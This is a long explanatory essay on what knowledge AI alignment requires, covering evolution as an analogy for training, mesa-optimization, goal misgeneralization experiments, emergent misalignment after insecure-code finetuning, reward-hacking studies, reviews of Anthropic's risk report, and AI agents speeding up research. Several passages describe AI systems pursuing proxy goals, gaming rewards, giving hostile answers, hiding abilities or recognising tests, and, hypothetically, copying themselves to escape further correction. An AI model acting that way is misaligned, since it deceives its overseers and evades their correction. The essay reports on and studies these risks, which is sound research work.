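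UK AISI's alignment team wants theorists to prove that certain training methods would become safe if the training were good enough. It wants these proofs because, according to its research agenda, ordinary learning theory treats a system's remaining errors as random, whereas a capable AI might choose when to make them. The team plans to fund work in complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems require, and in game theory. It also plans experiments in machine learning and cognitive science to check whether the theory applies to real systems. This gives mathematics a role again, but as one kind of evidence among several, whereas agent foundations researchers had hoped to settle the theory first.

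UK AISI also invites economists to contribute. Researchers can predict what a powerful AI will do by extrapolating from present models or by calculating the best strategy for an agent with unlimited or limited computing power. UK AISI asks whether behavioural economics or some other field would predict anything different. Behavioural economics grew partly out of the research on heuristics and biases that Yudkowsky recommended in 2007, and the question about limited computing power resembles the one Wang built his career on. A funder's list of subjects shows where it thinks useful ideas might be, but it will take years to learn which grants produced any.

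Some philosophers already work at AI companies. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations (updated)* (2026) listed four at Anthropic in March, including Askell and Carlsmith, and five at Google DeepMind. In July it added Harvey Lederman, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". Others work as consultants. One philosopher wrote in the comments that he gives a model a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points of its argument, and reports on how well it reasoned. He said the programming was completely beyond him. But someone finishing a doctorate in AI ethics complained that most openings at AI companies required programming experience.

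The number of philosophy jobs at AI companies is easy to exaggerate. The University of Richmond's *Why Are Big AI Labs Hiring So Many Philosophers?* (2026), which summarises an article in The Economist, mentions that philosophy graduates had a lower unemployment rate than computer science graduates in 2024, but a few dozen jobs at AI companies can't explain that difference. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports the suspicion that companies hire philosophers partly to look ethical. This is hard to rule out from hiring figures, though the philosophers at Anthropic have at least written a document that its engineers use in training.

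AI companies have hired philosophers before. In the comments on the Daily Nous list, Tim O'Keefe, a specialist in ancient philosophy, recalled a year as an "ontological engineer" at the company behind Cyc, Lenat's project to type in common knowledge. The company valued his ability to express statements and chains of reasoning in formal logic. He used his training every day, but the method did not lead to general AI. The University of Dundee's *From Dundee to Claude's constitution* (2026) quotes the philosopher Oisín Keohane's August 2026 warning about the new jobs: "anyone selling philosophy as a guarantee is overselling it."

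## 2015 to 2026: evolution as an argument about trained networks

In the early 2000s Yudkowsky studied evolutionary psychology to find out what an AI designer had to put into a mind. Deep learning made this approach look outdated, because networks were developing abilities nobody had put in. But people worried about AI kept one observation from the field, that evolution produced animals with goals of their own, and began using it to predict what training might do to a network.

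### Inherited modules or general learning

In 2015 Jacob Cannell argued on LessWrong that the site had relied too heavily on one school of psychology. His essay, *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, compares two hypotheses. The first is that people inherit many specialised mental programs, or modules, for tasks such as recognising faces and choosing mates. Tooby and Cosmides had defended this view in *The psychological foundations of culture* (1992), partly by arguing that a general-purpose learner would face too many possibilities to make progress. The second, which Cannell preferred, is that people inherit a learning method, a reward system, a rough layout for the brain and a few simple circuits, and learn nearly everything else.

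Cannell's best evidence came from brains with unusual inputs. In 2000 researchers reported that they had rerouted nerves from the eyes of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That region developed cells tuned to edges, like those Hubel and Wiesel had found in cats, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people find their way by clicking and listening for echoes, and scans in 2011 showed that they process the echoes largely in what is normally visual cortex. Cannell also pointed out that the main visual area has about 200 million neurons, far too many for genes to wire one by one. He thought genes specify a small pattern, which growth repeats, and experience determines the remaining wiring.

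A critic in the comments replied that different people's brains handle the same tasks in much the same places, and that damage to one place can leave someone unable to recognise faces. Many mammals can behave in complicated ways as soon as they are born. The critic also noted that the neural networks of the time translated worse than a person even after training on a million translated sentence pairs, which suggests that people start with more built-in knowledge.

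Cannell answered that damaging a computer also destroys its software, whether or not the software came with the machine. Animals with small brains and short lives have less to gain from learning, so they inherit more. He called the rewiring experiments "decisive" against modules, at least in the cortex.

That claim is too strong. The ferrets show that the hearing area isn't limited to sound, but their poorer sight may mean that some specialisation is inherited. The critic's point about data also still holds. Large language models train on trillions of tokens, while a person probably hears and reads fewer than a billion words by age twenty. But the dispute became less important for people building AI, because they could make up for missing instincts with more text. Cannell was mostly right about what a machine needs, whether or not he was right about brains.

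He also concluded that if an AI learns most of what it knows, the best way to make it safe is to control its training. He suggested testing AIs in simulated worlds without telling them that the worlds weren't real.

### From taste buds to training

Tooby and Cosmides also argued, in a passage quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, that an organism carries out the adaptations it inherited rather than working out how to have the most descendants. This argument doesn't depend on modules. Selection can't adjust what one animal does in one situation. People's taste, for example, still suits a world in which food was scarce. If taste buds did whatever was best for reproduction, someone with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to crave lettuce and find cheeseburgers disgusting.

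The argument about AI goes like this:

1. Natural selection preserves genes that leave more copies of themselves. Our ancestors didn't have to know this or care about it.
2. What they had were simpler desires, such as for sweet food and sex, which usually led to more descendants.
3. As long as conditions stayed about the same, satisfying these desires and leaving descendants mostly went together.
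4. Then conditions changed. People now use contraception and overeat, and they bring to both an intelligence that evolved because it helped their ancestors reproduce.
5. Gradient descent similarly strengthens whatever earned reward in training. If a simpler goal earns just as much there as the intended one, the reward doesn't favour either.
6. A network might therefore learn the simpler goal, or *proxy*, and pursue it skilfully once the two come apart.

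Understanding what evolution selected for doesn't make people want it. People who learn about natural selection don't usually decide to have as many children as possible. Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Hibbard about AI.

The version of the evolution argument most alignment researchers know comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. MIRI supported the work, and Garrabrant, who had led its research on logical induction, was one of the five authors. Hubinger and colleagues define an *optimizer* as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on some objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If it finds a network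 that itself searches, for example by comparing plans, the network is a second optimizer, and its objective may differ from the first's. They call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta".

"Risks from Learned Optimization" divides alignment into two problems. Developers have to choose a reward that matches what they want (*outer alignment*), and the network has to end up pursuing that reward (*inner alignment*). In the paper's example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed in a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it may go to either, since both goals would have earned full reward in training.

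Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as an illustration but based little of their argument on it. In a footnote, they write that they don't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and they call it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that selection can produce a mesa-optimizer. They also point out that it needn't produce one, since most organisms, such as plants, aren't trying to achieve anything.

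Evolutionary psychology's main contribution to alignment research has been one observation, rather than the list of parts for a mind that its advocates expected in 2001. A student can learn this observation in five minutes without reading *The Adapted Mind*. A course text, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), now explains inner alignment using the examples of contraception and the taste for sweet food.

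### Coins, cheese and keys

The argument had no experimental support for several years, until *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided some. The paper defined *goal misgeneralization* as a failure in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal, unlike an ordinary failure, in which the agent stops doing anything sensible.

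Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses this experiment to explain the idea.

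An agent that ignores the coin may still bump into it on its way to the end. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent picked up the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. It kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese. They rewarded another agent for opening chests, each of which took one key, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were worthless. This is perhaps the closest parallel to overeating, since the agent kept gathering something that had been scarce in training.

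The problem was easy to reduce. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were far better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. A later method, described in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), uses a program to search for the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, and trains the agent on those. Similarly, if contraceptives had been available for the last hundred thousand years, people would presumably want children more than they do. Natural selection could not plan for such cases, but developers can add them to training in advance, provided they think of them or have a program that can find them.

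Predicting which proxy an agent will learn is harder. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, going by colour instead of shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, training most agents first on one object and then on another, and tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects.

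Brown and Young gave each object a score and predicted the agents' choices from the difference between scores, much as Christiano and colleagues had done for human preferences. On pairs not used to fit the scores, this predicted which object an agent would choose more often with 89.73% accuracy. After training on a second goal, agents still somewhat preferred features of their first. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being crosses, an agent learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

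Kamin's rats had been similarly slow to learn about a second signal. Brown and Young, inspired partly by Rescorla's equation for conditioning, used a small model of the same general kind to predict what their agents would pursue. The useful psychology here was the psychology of learning. Evolutionary psychology suggests that an agent may acquire a proxy, but does not predict whether it will prefer crosses or the colour red.

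### Language models

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, produced a very clean generalization failure in a small language model, Google's Gemma 3 with a billion weights. They put the label A or B in front of each school science question and trained the model to imitate two characters equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse.

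Next they used reinforcement learning on questions labelled A only, with a reward for correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but on the same questions labelled B it fell from 40% to zero. The model still knew the science, but it now answered as Alice whatever the label. Training on B instead made it always answer as Bob.

The mathematics is simple if you treat the model as a mixture of fixed characters. Let character i appear with probability w and earn an average reward r, and let r̄ be the average for the whole mixture. Training changes the score behind that character's probability at a rate of

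w(r − r̄).

Suppose Alice and Bob each appear half the time, and on questions labelled A she earns 0.6 and he earns nothing. The average is 0.3, so she is 0.3 above it and he is 0.3 below. Her score therefore rises at a rate of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and his falls at the same rate. Biologists use a similar equation for genes, in which a variant becomes more common if its fitness is above average. But neither equation describes what happens outside the conditions in which selection took place.

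Barzdukas and colleagues built the failure in on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often it would happen by accident. It does show that good results in training can hide the failure completely. In another version, they labelled questions with years. After training on 2025 questions, the model did poorly on those for 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions didn't help with 2027, so a developer who kept retraining such a model would always be a year behind.

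IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study in which harmful and harmless requests were written in different styles. The models learned to respond to the style rather than to whether a request was harmful, much as the CoinRun agent had relied on position.

The strangest result fits the evolution analogy rather badly. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards it gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what to do when bored, while the original model gave none. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The effect didn't appear when the user in the examples had asked for insecure code, say for a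 class.

Betley and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralization because the bad behaviour is diffuse and doesn't seem to serve any goal. The analogy with taste buds would lead us to expect a model that liked writing insecure code. Instead, the model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant would give a user insecure code. This generalisation probably depends on having already read a great deal about people, and animals have no equivalent of that reading before natural selection acts on them.

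Learning to exploit rewards doesn't always lead to wider misbehaviour. In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two large models in settings where they could get reward without doing the task properly. Both learned to do so and tried it in some unfamiliar settings, but showed almost no wider misbehaviour. Nobody can yet reliably predict whether a given kind of training will produce it.

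### What genes can specify

In 2022 Alex Turner, a researcher at Berkeley, and Quintin Pope, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, began to argue that people had drawn the wrong lessons from evolution. Turner's essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* starts with the example of trying to make an AI value trees. The AI will probably form a concept of a tree as it learns, but before training you can't know where in the network that concept will be, so you can't write code that finds it and attaches a reward.

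Genes face the same difficulty with a concept like death or family. They can build a circuit that responds to signals in a known place, such as the nerve cells of the eye, and perhaps makes it rewarding to look at something like a baby's face. But they can't do this for the thought of cheating on a partner, because that thought has no fixed location in the brain. Caring about other people doesn't seem to require the concept of a person to form in about the same spot in everyone, since people blind from birth still care about others even though their brain functions are arranged quite differently.

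If this is right, human values come from fairly simple rewards and a lifetime of learning, and a child's development is a better guide to AI training than the evolution of the species. Turner first estimated a chance of under 4% that genes act directly on several interesting kinds of thought. He raised the estimate to 8% after talking to Ngo and later lowered it to 3%.

Readers suggested ways around the problem. Cannell, who had argued in 2015 that much is learned, thought evolution had solved it repeatedly. A simple inborn circuit only has to match the right concept roughly, at one stage of development, and the learned concept can then take over. Newly hatched geese do something like this when they follow the first large moving thing they see, which is usually their mother. Another commenter pointed out that animals were managing hunger, danger and mating long before they had large brains.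 Genes could therefore connect new learning to old signals from the body, and the concept of food, for example, would acquire its value because food satisfies hunger.

Other evidence in the discussion supported Turner. According to one reader, newer research suggests that people inherit a tendency to notice snake-like shapes, which makes a fear of snakes easier to learn. Psychologists used to think people inherited the fear itself. Even some visual illusions vary with experience. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads make one of two equal lines look longer. A 1960s study found that American students saw the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in the Kalahari weren't fooled.

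The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller also objected, in *The heritability of human values*, that people's values are partly heritable, so genes must affect them. That is compatible with Turner's view, since genes could affect values by making simple rewards stronger or weaker. One commenter guessed that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the inherited reward system, but millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants.

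Turner's argument is a serious problem for the idea of a ready-made program for each kind of social situation, but it weakens the analogy with training much less. If genes can specify a response to sweetness on the tongue but not to the concept of reproductive success, that helps explain why people ended up wanting sweetness and not reproductive success.

### Is training like natural selection?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) challenged the comparison between evolution and AI training. The paper was a reply to people who expected an AI's abilities to expand suddenly into many new areas while its good behaviour failed to keep up. They often cited humans, who went from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change.

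His explanation was that nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies. A brain that makes two small changes a second for twenty years makes about 1.2 billion in a generation, while natural selection makes one. Once culture let people pass on even a ten-thousandth of what they learned, progress became roughly 100,000 times faster. AI developers have no similar loss to recover, because they adjust the network's own weights and keep the result. They spend most of their computing power on that rather than on breeding learners and discarding them.

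He also argued that a difference in goals between ancient and modern people doesn't show what happens when one trained system meets something new. Each brain starts learning afresh, and no one alive today grew up in the ancestral world, so ancient and modern people are the products of different training runs. The usual story instead treats the ancestral world as training and the modern world as the test.

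Pope concluded that people shouldn't use evolution to forecast AI at all, even as an illustration. He compared evolution to a car company whose cars explode because its owners, "insane space clowns", use landmines as hubcaps, and said other car makers have nothing to learn from it.

The essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, and critics soon answered it. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* objects that Pope's account of evolutionary history is misleading. Songbirds and whales also learn from their elders, for instance, so passing on knowledge can't be the whole explanation for human progress. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that rejecting every past case whose mechanism differs from AI's would rule out nearly all past cases.

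*More examples of goal misgeneralization* points out that whenever an AI acts, you can count everything it has experienced so far as training and the present moment as the test. Continued learning therefore doesn't remove the danger, since the AI might prevent further correction, for example by copying itself to a computer where nobody is training it.

This answers Pope's objection as it applies to AI, but the standard example, a love of ice cream, still has a problem. Someone who loves ice cream grew up eating it, and it activated the reward circuits she was born with. Her brain learned what those circuits rewarded. The mismatch is between the circuits and reproduction, which is more like a developer choosing the wrong reward than a network learning the wrong goal from the right reward. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, much of the example is about outer alignment, although people usually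 use it to explain inner alignment.

Yudkowsky and Soares put the analogy between evolution and training at the centre of their 2025 book. One of their examples is sucralose. Our ancestors did better if they ate high-energy food, so people evolved a taste for sweetness, and eventually they manufactured a sweetener that provides almost no energy. Nobody who knew only that natural selection favours well-fed animals would have predicted this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a powerful AI's preferences to be related to its training in a similarly roundabout way, and therefore to leave little room for human beings.

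Their argument can work even if gradient descent differs from natural selection, because it requires only that selecting for a result doesn't reliably produce something that wants that result. The coin and maze experiments support this premise without relying on biology. The argument is weaker when it moves from "not reliably" to "almost never". Human evolution is a single case, in which nobody was checking the results or changing the conditions to correct them. In CoinRun, moving the coin in one training level out of fifty made a large difference.

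## Forecasting what knowledge alignment will require

Like human evolution, the AGI reading lists of the 2000s are close to a single case. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating from a short record says that if you start with no idea how often something succeeds, and it has succeeded s times in n tries, the next try has a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success. By this rule, after one failed forecast of which disciplines will matter, the next has a one in three chance of being right, falling to one in twelve after ten straight failures.

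The rule assumes independent tries, and these weren't independent. Yudkowsky, Goertzel and Wang knew one another's work, and all three expected people to design most of a mind's machinery. When training replaced design, it undermined all their lists at once, so the record probably counts for little more than one failure. Some early forecasts also did well, such as Moravec's on hardware and Hutter's on compression. A forecast of what alignment will need should therefore draw on more cases from elsewhere.

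### Tracing inventions back to their sources

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense used Project Hindsight to find out what it had gained from its spending on research. Teams of scientists and engineers studied the history of 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris missile and a transport aircraft, and listed the research "events" that had made each one better than its predecessor. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in 1967 that hardly any of these events came from research done purely out of curiosity.

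The National Science Foundation, which pays for a lot of curiosity-driven science, commissioned its own study, TRACES. Published in 1968, it followed the history of five inventions, including the contraceptive pill and the video recorder, much further back. Eight years later, the physiologist Julius Comroe and the anaesthetist Robert Dripps did a similar study of medicine. They had doctors vote on the most important recent advances in treating heart and lung disease, then worked with specialists to identify the papers that had made those advances possible.

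| Study | Starting point | How far back | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | About 20 years | 710 events: 91% technology, 9% science, and only 0.3% science with no practical aim |
| TRACES | 5 inventions | About 50 years | About 340 events: 70% research with no practical aim, 20% research with one, 10% development |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 529 key papers, 41% of them with no medical aim when the work was done |

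Most of the gap between 0.3% and 70% probably comes from the time window. Sherwin and Isenson themselves pointed out that if they had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, the older science would have outweighed everything else. The choice of cases matters too. In 2003 Jonathan Grant and colleagues tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies. They couldn't reproduce the method reliably, and when they used a more systematic one, they classed only 2% to 21% of the underlying research as basic.

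The same thing happens with the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. If you go back six years, you find graphics-card programming, a large set of labelled photographs and some tricks for training. If you go back twenty, you still miss Rumelhart's paper on backpropagation, and you have to go back more than fifty to reach Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on cats. Whether psychology and neuroscience contributed almost nothing or some of the central ideas therefore depends on how far back the historian looks. It also depends on the invention, since diffusion models, for example, owe more to physics.

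All three studies also started from successes, so they can't show how much research in each field led nowhere. Suppose one field publishes 10,000 papers and 40 turn out to be essential, while another publishes 1,000 and 20 are essential. The larger field supplies two-thirds of the essential papers, but a paper in the smaller field is five times as likely to be essential. Funders need to know how likely a paper in each field is to be essential, which nobody can calculate from these studies.

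The TRACES figures on timing may be more useful. Research without a practical aim was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the invention, and about 90% of it was complete ten years before the invention. If alignment follows the same pattern and developers have good methods by 2035, most of the basic science behind those methods already exists. A newcomer with a ten-year horizon would then do better to search old literature for usable ideas than to start a new branch of theory. However, the figures come from five inventions, which is a weak basis for a forecast, and AI may shorten the delay between basic research and invention.

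### Discounting lists made in advance

One reading of the AGI record is that people should trust engineering and experiment, and give little weight to lists of required knowledge written before a working system exists. Anthropic took roughly this position in its 2023 statement "Core Views on AI Safety", which argued that safety methods are very hard to plan in advance and need repeated testing on real models.

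The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel supplied much of the evidence for this view in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), although he was writing about Yudkowsky's probabilities rather than his reading lists. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. In 2001 he expected his own team's AI to surpass people "probably around 2008 or 2010". In the 2008 debate with Hanson, he pictured a small team in a basement building an AI from a few deep insights and little computing power. Garfinkel thought the AI of the time had strongly influenced this picture, because people then improved programs by writing better code rather than by training them.

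He also rebutted one of Yudkowsky's arguments for it, that a person's genes fit into less than a gigabyte. This might limit how long a program for a human-level learner has to be, but it doesn't limit how much computation the learner needs, because a short program can take an enormous amount. Deep learning has confirmed this, since the code for training a language model is short compared with an operating system, and the training run occupies thousands of chips for months.

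Garfinkel said he had picked out bad predictions by Yudkowsky, and that a fuller survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Garfinkel also hadn't properly read the technical papers he criticised. His essay is good evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident, but it can't show how Yudkowsky's record compares with anyone else's.

Ngo objected that almost nobody else had a record to compare. He argued that people who break new ground make big claims and will inevitably get some of them wrong. He thought such people are worth listening to mainly to learn which ideas deserve attention, and that their exact probabilities matter much less. Garfinkel replied that whether someone is original is a separate question from whether you should adopt his probabilities.

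Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, estimated a chance of over 50% that giving a beginner a typical set of existing alignment papers would help them become an effective researcher. He guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance below 1%. Those estimates are too far apart for someone to decide what to study by taking both men's ideas seriously.

Ngo answered that you should adjust for a thinker's overconfidence and then weigh his outlook as a whole. For example, a project might be worth funding only if certain claims of Yudkowsky's are true, which Yudkowsky puts at 90% and Ngo at 10%. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then giving it 30% of the weight and Ngo's 70%, yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20%. The project then looks twice as good as it did on Ngo's estimate alone, but that difference matters less than most other uncertainties in deciding on a grant.

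Ngo's method suits a funder who can support many projects, while Shah's worry applies to a student who can follow only one or two courses of study. For that student, Yudkowsky's record is a good reason not to base a whole curriculum on one person's theory. But Garfinkel's point about the AI of the time also applies now. Today's advice to learn how to run experiments on language models comes from people who work with them, and it could look just as dated if the methods change.

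### Advice for a kind of AI that nobody built

Others argue that the success of AI systems nobody fully understands doesn't refute the early advice. That advice was for people who meant to build an AI by understanding it, and nobody built one that way.

Yudkowsky holds a version of this view. His "The Rocket Alignment Problem" (2018) makes much the same point as Soares's earlier example of Shannon's chess program. It imagines people trying to reach the Moon without knowing Newton's mechanics. They can't say where to point a rocket even in an ideal case, and bigger engines won't help. His 2025 book with Soares adds that AI developers now have more powerful systems, the equivalent of the bigger engines.

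Developers accept that they don't fully understand AI. *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), has a section titled "Intellect we don't fully understand". People disagree about whether testing and correcting such an AI can make it safe, or whether someone has to understand it first.

This reading supports the claim that a designed mind would need a theory, but not the forecast that a small team could find the theory and finish the mind by about 2010. That forecast was part of the reason for learning the recommended subjects. MIRI's later mathematical programme had more people and more time, and also ended without a design. After two failures, anyone who recommends the approach should explain what would make a third attempt quicker.

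It's also hard to say what evidence would count against the reading. A few more years of well-behaved models wouldn't count against it, because its supporters expect trouble only from much more capable ones. One fair test would be whether researchers can predict, from a model's training, what it will do in unfamiliar situations. If they become good at this by experiment alone, the case for developing a theory first gets much weaker. So far they can predict the behaviour of small agents that chase crosses and gems, but not emergent misbehaviour in language models.

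### Spreading the bets

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks when few other researchers were interested. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research funded a small programme under Hinton that held the group together. Some people conclude from such stories that funders should back many disciplines, since the useful one may be out of fashion. The British AI Security Institute follows this reasoning in giving grants to researchers ranging from complexity theorists to cognitive scientists.

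The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave it a mathematical form in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). His insight was that a community can do best by spreading people over rival methods even when everyone agrees on which method looks most promising. Here is a simple example. Method A has an 80% chance of being the right approach and method B has 20%. If a method is right, each researcher working on it has an independent 3% chance of solving the problem. With 100 researchers on A, the chance of success is

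0.8 × (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) = 76%.

Moving 25 of them to B raises it to

0.8 × (1 − 0.97⁷⁵) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.97²⁵) = 83%.

The hundredth researcher working on A mostly repeats what the other 99 would have found anyway. But with fewer than about 45 researchers, the best plan is to put all of them on A. In 2014, when MIRI had three full-time researchers, a small field might reasonably have concentrated on its best guess. Doing so is much harder to justify for a field with thousands of people and large budgets.

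The calculation depends on the 20%, and we can't estimate that number for other minority views from the success of neural networks. Flare and de Garis's artificial brain were minority views too, and one unpopular idea succeeding doesn't mean that unpopular ideas usually do. The three tracing studies have the same weakness. A funder can reduce the problem by paying for small trials in many fields and expanding the ones that produce something other researchers use. This is a good policy for a government but little help to a student, who can't divide their training among that many fields.

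### Deep learning had a scoreboard

All three readings apply a lesson from a past success to alignment, which is still unsolved. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton knew within days whether a change to their network had worked, because they had labelled photographs and could count the mistakes. Trial and error worked better than theory under those conditions. Alignment researchers can count some kinds of misbehaviour, but they most fear failures that a model hides or that appear only once the model is powerful.

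Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour without anyone knowing is "very unlikely". The company bases this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of the training it actually used, and tests of the finished models. It lists as limitations that models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly with scale.

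Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

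METR (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier review of Anthropic's February report. METR agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research dangerously was very low, largely because other evidence showed that the model couldn't do the work. It found Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. A staff survey had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

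Both times, the reassurance came from what models couldn't do, and it gets weaker with every new model. So alignment hasn't yet had a success like deep learning's in 2012, and nobody can yet say which disciplines one will depend on. Developers' current methods may turn out to be the right ones, but the low risk so far isn't much evidence for them.

The reviews also point to missing skills, since the survey's faults are ones that social scientists learn to avoid in their first methods course. It is harder to measure a tendency that the subject may conceal. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent", with no settled ways of measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Until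 someone solves this, alignment experiments will give less reliable lessons than image recognition experiments did.

### What agents can already do

The supply of skills is also changing. If AI systems do most of the coding, a discipline such as programming can be essential to alignment without anyone needing to study it.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents, working without human intervention, finished 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so part of the increase may come from choosing more suitable ones.

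Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running finished models. Programming therefore still limits progress. Engineers who can work on that code are still scarce, while people who can monitor a training run are becoming easier to find. According to OpenAI's September report, attendance fell during 2026 at the regular sessions some teams held to help researchers fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them.

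The September report also explains why this makes other skills more valuable. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up a larger share of people's time and limit how fast the work goes. Suppose a researcher spends 60 hours of a 100-hour project on coding and experiments and 40 on choosing the question and judging the results. If agents make the coding and experiments ten times as fast, the project takes 6 + 40 = 46 hours. That is only about twice as fast, and choosing and judging now take up 87% of the time instead of 40%.

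The available measurements are at least consistent with this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (range 1.5 to 2.8), and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge the estimate well.

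At OpenAI, high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote. Between February and July, more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. In interviews for the November report, researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an advantage in ideas. This is a small sample of opinions, but it suggests judgement may not stay scarce for long either.

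### Asking the right question and checking the answer

Mathematics shows the change most clearly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, compared with four in the best full year before that. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's internal models.

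In all these cases, somebody had already stated the problem, often decades earlier. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points that lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as both simple to explain and mathematically deep. Erdős left thousands of such questions, but alignment researchers have very few.

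Attempts at a well-stated problem are now cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the 372 results that OpenAI released in October, out of about 4,000 problems it had given its model, and puts the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000 per result. If someone could write down a theorem whose truth would make a powerful AI safe, proving it might cost a similar amount. MIRI spent much of the 2010s hiring people who could prove theorems, but it still lacked a good definition of the goal. Cheaper proofs would make such a definition more valuable than it was then, and skill at finding proofs less valuable.

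Checking has also split, with machines doing only some parts of it well. About 42% of the October results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Lean guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to compare that statement with the question the mathematician asked. Four days after the release, nobody had finished that comparison. The translation into Lean can go wrong in small ways. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if you declare the numbers as natural numbers, so a careless translation of a hard theorem may be easy to prove and mean something else.

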